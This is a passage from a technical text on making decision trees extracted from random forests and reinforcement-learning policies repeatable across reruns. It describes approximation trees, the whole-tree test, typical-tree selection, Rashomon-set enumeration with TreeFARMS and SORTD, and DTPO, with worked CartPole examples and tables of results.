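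3. For each rival, estimate the probability that a rerun with a new sample of the same size would prefer it, and add up these probabilities.
4. If the sum is at most a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, make the split. Otherwise, enlarge the sample and go back to step 2.
5. If the sample reaches a cap, make the best split found so far.

The program generates an artificial input by taking a real one, adding random noise to its numerical variables and occasionally changing a category. At lower nodes, it starts only from real inputs that reached that node. The candidate thresholds are midpoints between neighbouring values in the real data, so every run chooses from the same list.

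For a single rival, the condition in step 4 follows from the earlier formula for the chance that a rerun picks the other test. The observed gap $\hat g$ has to satisfy

$$\hat g > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},$$

where $s$ is again the standard deviation of one input's contribution to the gap, and $Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The inequality printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, and would accept any lead, however small.

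If the current sample of $n$ inputs gives a probability $p$ that is too high, the next sample size is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the best CartPole test leads by 0.007 in a sample of 1,000 states, with $s = 0.3$. The chance $p$ that a rerun picks the rival is then 0.30. To reduce $p$ to $\alpha = 0.10$, the sample must be about six times as large, since $Z_{0.10} = 1.28$ and $Z_{0.30} = 0.52$. The larger sample also gives a new estimate of the lead. If the lead shrinks to 0.005 in 6,000 states, $p$ is still 0.18, and the next sample size is about 11,800. If $p$ had started at 0.45, the first increase would have been about a hundredfold.

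When two tests have the same true score, the observed gap still meets the condition for $\alpha = 0.10$ in about 7% of samples, and the program then makes a split that a rerun would reverse half the time. Testing again after each enlargement of the sample makes this error more likely. However, adding up the probabilities for all rivals makes the condition stricter than necessary, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker consider their control of $\alpha$ conservative overall.

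### How often the trees repeated

In the simulation described earlier, all 100 runs gave the same structure only when the cap reached a million inputs per node. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also tested eight real data sets with a cap of 500,000 and $\alpha = 0.1$. They compared approximation trees with baseline trees, each built entirely from one sample generated at the root and nine times the size of the training data. Both kinds had up to six layers, including the root. They counted two trees as the same only if all the variables and thresholds matched.

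| Data set | Baseline: structures in 100 runs | Baseline: runs with the most common one | Approximation trees: structures in 100 runs | Approximation trees: runs with the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast tumours | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
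| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

Nearly every baseline tree was unique on most of the data sets. Approximation trees were much more repeatable, but the improvement comes from the extra data. For the depression questionnaire, the baseline had 4,500 inputs for the whole tree, while an approximation tree could use 500,000 at each node. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect a baseline with that much data at every node to behave similarly. The test helps by showing which nodes need the extra data.

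The tolerance applies to one split at a time. In the earlier calculation, 31 tests that each had a 0.9 chance of repeating gave a repeat rate of only 4% for the whole tree. The observed rates are higher because many splits beat their alternatives by much more than the condition requires. Closer splits take a lot of computation, and those for the depression questionnaire often reached the cap.

Approximation trees therefore reduce variation from the sample, but require many more queries to the teacher. They leave the teacher fixed, but Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add a second test that partly accounts for variation in the teacher. A forest trained on new data would give slightly different predictions. At each node, the test checks whether the forest's predictions for ten random inputs differ by more than this sampling error. If they don't, further splits might only describe noise in the forest.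 In 500 simulated data sets whose true rule had a single split, the test allowed a split at the root in all but three, and never allowed a second.

This stopping test requires an estimate of how much the teacher's predictions would vary with new training data. Statisticians have derived one for random forests, but Zhou, Zhou and Hooker know of few such results for other models. For a neural policy, an experimenter could retrain the network several times and measure how much its predictions vary, but this would take far more computation than the extraction.

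### Comparing whole trees

Zhou, Xu and Hooker apply the same kind of test to complete trees. Their program fits 100 candidate trees, each to its own artificial sample, and groups together trees that test the same variables at the same positions. It then draws a fresh sample and keeps the tree with the lowest loss in each group. If a rerun would be too likely to select another group, the program enlarges the sample and fits new candidates.

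They compared this method with approximation trees on the mammogram and breast-tumour data, using trees of depth 3, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a cap of 100,000. The table shows how many of 100 runs gave the most common structure:

| Data set | 1,000 inputs, never enlarged | Approximation trees | Whole-tree test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44 | 80 | 100 |
| Breast tumours | 11 | 14 | 94 |

Zhou, Xu and Hooker suspect that approximation trees do worse because each split depends on the ones above it, which makes the overall chance of a change harder to control. But in the 2018 experiment, approximation trees repeated in 69 of 100 runs on the breast-tumour data, even though they were deeper and their thresholds also had to match. That experiment had a cap five times as high and used different noise to generate inputs. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a method's repeat rate under one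 set of settings will hold under others.

The whole-tree test brought no visible improvement on the breast-tumour data when the trees could reach depth 7, as the analysis of deeper trees predicts. The test works for other kinds of model because it needs only a set of candidates and a loss. For short lists of if-then rules on the same data, the most common structure appeared in all 100 runs, up from 33.

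### When the inputs come from running a policy

The teachers in these experiments were random forests, and the programs could generate as many independent inputs as they needed. The states an agent visits, however, are not independent. Suppose 10,000 states from a few long CartPole episodes carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the best test leads by 0.01. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $s = 0.3$, the formula gives a 1% chance that a rerun picks the rival, but the true chance is about 23%, so the program would stop collecting data too early. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping one state per episode or by estimating the noise from differences between whole episodes.

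Generating states for a deep node is also harder. Random noise can turn a real CartPole state into one that the agent would never reach, for example by changing the angle without changing the corresponding angular velocity. Running the policy to collect states avoids this problem but can take a long time. If one state in a thousand reaches the node, collecting 500,000 usable states requires 500 million steps.

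The method can still work if all the states come from the teacher's episodes, because their distribution is then fixed. VIPER makes this harder because each round's tree affects the data collected for the next. Stabilising only the last tree would still leave each run with its own accumulated data, so the experimenter would have to stabilise the tree in every round to keep the distribution the same. Even if each round's tree repeated 86% of the time, all ten trees in a ten-round run would repeat only 22% of the time.

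### Choosing a typical tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis leave the tree learner alone and choose among its results. Their method was designed for hospitals that retrain a model as new patients arrive, and it has five steps:

1. Set aside a random part of the training data as a first batch.
2. Fit a collection of trees to resampled versions of the first batch, with different limits on depth and leaf size.
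3. Fit a second collection in the same way to all the training data.
4. For each tree in the second collection, calculate its average path distance to the trees in the first, and measure its predictive power on held-out data.
5. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one measure without losing on the other, and choose from the rest.

The user chooses the final tree, for example the one with the smallest average distance among those within 5% of the best predictive power. Across six health-care data sets, step 5 left five trees on average and never more than nine.

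A tree close to many others is likely to resemble whatever the next extraction returns. In a simple case, choosing such a tree works like a majority vote. Suppose each tree has one test, and 55% of extractions test angular velocity while 45% test cart velocity. If the experimenter compares candidates with 101 independently extracted trees, cart velocity wins only about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 trees it almost never does. Independence matters because trees fitted to resamples of a single log share that log's chance patterns. With a teacher available, the experimenter can easily record a new log for each tree.

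The average results compare the two ends of the final selection:

| Tree chosen | Predictive power (AUC) | Average distance, % of maximum | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest predictive power | 0.800 | 4.06 | 55.9 |
| smallest distance | 0.763 | 2.51 | 43.5 |

AUC measures predictive power here as the probability that a tree scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The more stable tree has a 38% smaller distance and 4.6% less predictive power. Ordinary CART would return neither tree, so the 38% isn't an improvement over CART. Bertsimas and Digalakis also compared the more stable tree with the standard choice, a CART tree tuned by cross-validation. The more stable tree had higher average predictive power on three of the six data sets.

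The distances in the table measure how close a chosen tree is to the first collection, not how often the whole procedure would choose the same tree again. Bertsimas and Digalakis give one example of repeating the whole procedure, using data on patients with sarcoma, a type of tumour. They ran both procedures on half the data and then on all of it. The two cross-validated trees were 11.21% of the maximum distance apart and differed in depth and number of variables. The two trees from the new method were only 0.18% apart and tested the same variables, with one threshold moving by about 7% of its range. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case.

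For a policy, average reward could replace AUC. Since the method treats the tree learner as a black box, each tree in the collections could come from a complete run of VIPER. This would account for variation from the feedback between trees and data as well as from the sample, but it would require a separate run for every tree. The collections could also include trees from retrained networks, but then the typical tree would not describe any particular network.

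### Listing all the near-optimal trees

An experimenter can also report the whole Rashomon set instead of a single tree. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the program that McTavish and colleagues used to count equivalent trees. TreeFARMS scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty per leaf, and lists every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the lowest. In extraction, the error rate would be how often the tree disagrees with the teacher.

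Checking every tree would be impossible, because ten yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of four allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees. TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece and calculates the lowest score each unfinished tree could reach. If that score is too high, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

Refitting a tree to many resampled data sets is a poor substitute for enumerating the near-optimal trees. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ of them in 46 seconds. In the same time, the alternatives, which included CART and random forests on resampled data, found at most about 20,000 distinct trees, most of them not near-optimal. A hundred repeated extractions can therefore show how much a procedure varies, but very little of the range of near-optimal trees.

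The full set is more stable than its best member. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes $k$ of $n$ cases, the new best tree was already in the original set, provided that the set's tolerance $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\epsilon \geq \frac{2k}{n \times \text{best score}}.$$

This holds because removing $k$ of $n$ states changes any tree's score by at most $k/n$, so the difference between two trees' scores changes by at most $2k/n$. With 10,000 states and a best score of 0.10, removing 100 states requires a tolerance of 0.02, or 20% of the best score. The best tree may change, but the new best tree will be on the old list. For a completely new log, $k$ equals $n$ and the guarantee is useless, although random errors in a large sample would usually change the scores much less than this worst case.

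A computer can check which claims hold in all $10^8$ trees, which are too many for a person to study. Xin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance of each variable across the set. In data on whether drivers accept a coupon for a bar, two variables about how often they go to bars were the most important in every near-optimal tree. In the rearrest data, variables about prior offences were very important in some trees but not in all. An engineer could make a claim that holds in all of a policy's near-optimal trees without worrying about which one a rerun would return.

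The set can become too large to store. For the rearrest data, a low leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15% gave $10^{12}$ trees, and the program then has to work from a random sample. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by listing the best trees first. Its program, SORTD, keeps sorted lists of subtrees for the two sides of each split and always combines the remaining pair with the lowest total objective value. If the left subtrees have values of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, the first three combinations have values of 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. A user who stops early still has the best trees, in order. SORTD produced the same sets as TreeFARMS up to 100 times faster.

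A short list of the best trees may be enough to identify the most important variables. On 29 data sets, Arslan and colleagues compared the top five variables from the best 10,000 trees with those from shorter lists. The best 100 trees gave nearly the same five on 26 data sets, and the single best tree did so on 19. The full ranking of variables was less stable, and even the best 100 trees reproduced it well on only 17.

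Enumeration removes the arbitrary choice among near-optimal trees, but the experimenter still has to choose the leaf penalty and the depth limit. Both programs accept only yes-or-no features, so the experimenter must also pick thresholds for each of CartPole's four continuous variables, and different thresholds give a different set of trees. The teacher and the distribution of states can still change between runs.

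### Training a tree without a teacher

Vos and Verwer avoid extraction altogether. Their algorithm, DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), trains a tree by reinforcement learning. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
2. Raise the target probability of the good actions and lower that of the bad ones.
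3. Fit a completely new tree to these targets, and keep it if it improves the training objective.

Every ten rounds, the program tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action. At the end, it returns the best of these versions. A neural network helps estimate the value of states during training, but it is not part of the final policy.

DTPO's tree is itself the policy, so it has no teacher to misrepresent or whose poor play it could copy. In a game where a tiger must catch an antelope, VIPER's trees won 27% of the time because the networks they copied won only 19%, while DTPO's trees always won. With at most 16 leaves, however, DTPO did much worse than VIPER on some other tasks. Training also takes a lot of computation, at about 15 million steps per tree.

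Removing the teacher doesn't remove the variation between seeds. Vos and Verwer report the average reward over three seeds with its standard error:

| Task | DTPO | VIPER | VIPER's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493.8 ± 6.2 | 367.1 ± 121.1 | 305.6 ± 112.0 |
| CartPole, starting with the pole hanging down | 413.6 ± 52.3 | 444.0 ± 18.4 | 599.1 ± 104.0 |
| 8 × 8 maze with unreliable moves | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |

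On ordinary CartPole, DTPO was far more consistent than VIPER, though much of VIPER's variation probably came from its teachers. In the maze, DTPO varied more. These results are for rewards only, and Vos and Verwer do not compare the trees' tests across seeds. The tests probably vary too. DTPO fits a new tree to a new random batch up to 1,500 times in one run, so a near-tied split can change many times before the end. Each tree also determines which states appear in the next batch, as in VIPER.

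DTPO therefore suits an engineer who needs a readable controller and can accept whichever good tree training returns, but it can't help someone explain a network that is already in use.

### Repeatable trees that misdescribe the teacher

An extraction procedure that always returned a single "push left" leaf would be perfectly repeatable but would match the teacher poorly. More realistic trees can have the same problem when the size limit prevents them from expressing the teacher's policy. Suppose a CartPole teacher follows the rule from earlier and pushes right when $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, where $\theta$ is the angle and $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity. If the angle is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 and the angular velocity between −2 and 2, the best one-test tree splits on angular velocity at 0 and matches the teacher in 92.5% of states. The best split on the angle matches it in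 only 57.5%.

The gap is so wide that practically every run will choose angular velocity, and more data will only fix the threshold more firmly at 0. Yet the tree wrongly suggests that the teacher ignores the angle. When the pole leans right at 0.1 and is swinging left at 0.2, the teacher pushes right and the tree pushes left. An approximation tree with one test would make the same mistake on every run. Every one-test tree in the Rashomon set could also leave out the angle, so a claim can be true of every tree in the set but false of the teacher.

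In the results published by Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, stabilising the structure of the trees also made them much more repeatable without noticeably improving their fidelity to the forest. On the binary data sets, their approximation trees agreed with the forest on a little over 80% of inputs at almost any decision threshold, and the baseline trees did about as well.

Some choices of inputs can make a tree more repeatable but less relevant. Zhou, Xu and Hooker generated each variable separately, ignoring the correlations between them. Trees of depth 3 became more stable because the inputs covered a wider range and separated the candidate splits better. But as they point out, the candidates may differ mainly on combinations of values that rarely occur in practice. Suppose a policy's tree has a near-tie between splitting on angular velocity and on cart velocity. If the two are sampled separately,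 they no longer move together as they do on a real cart, and the same variable might be chosen every time because of states the agent never visits.
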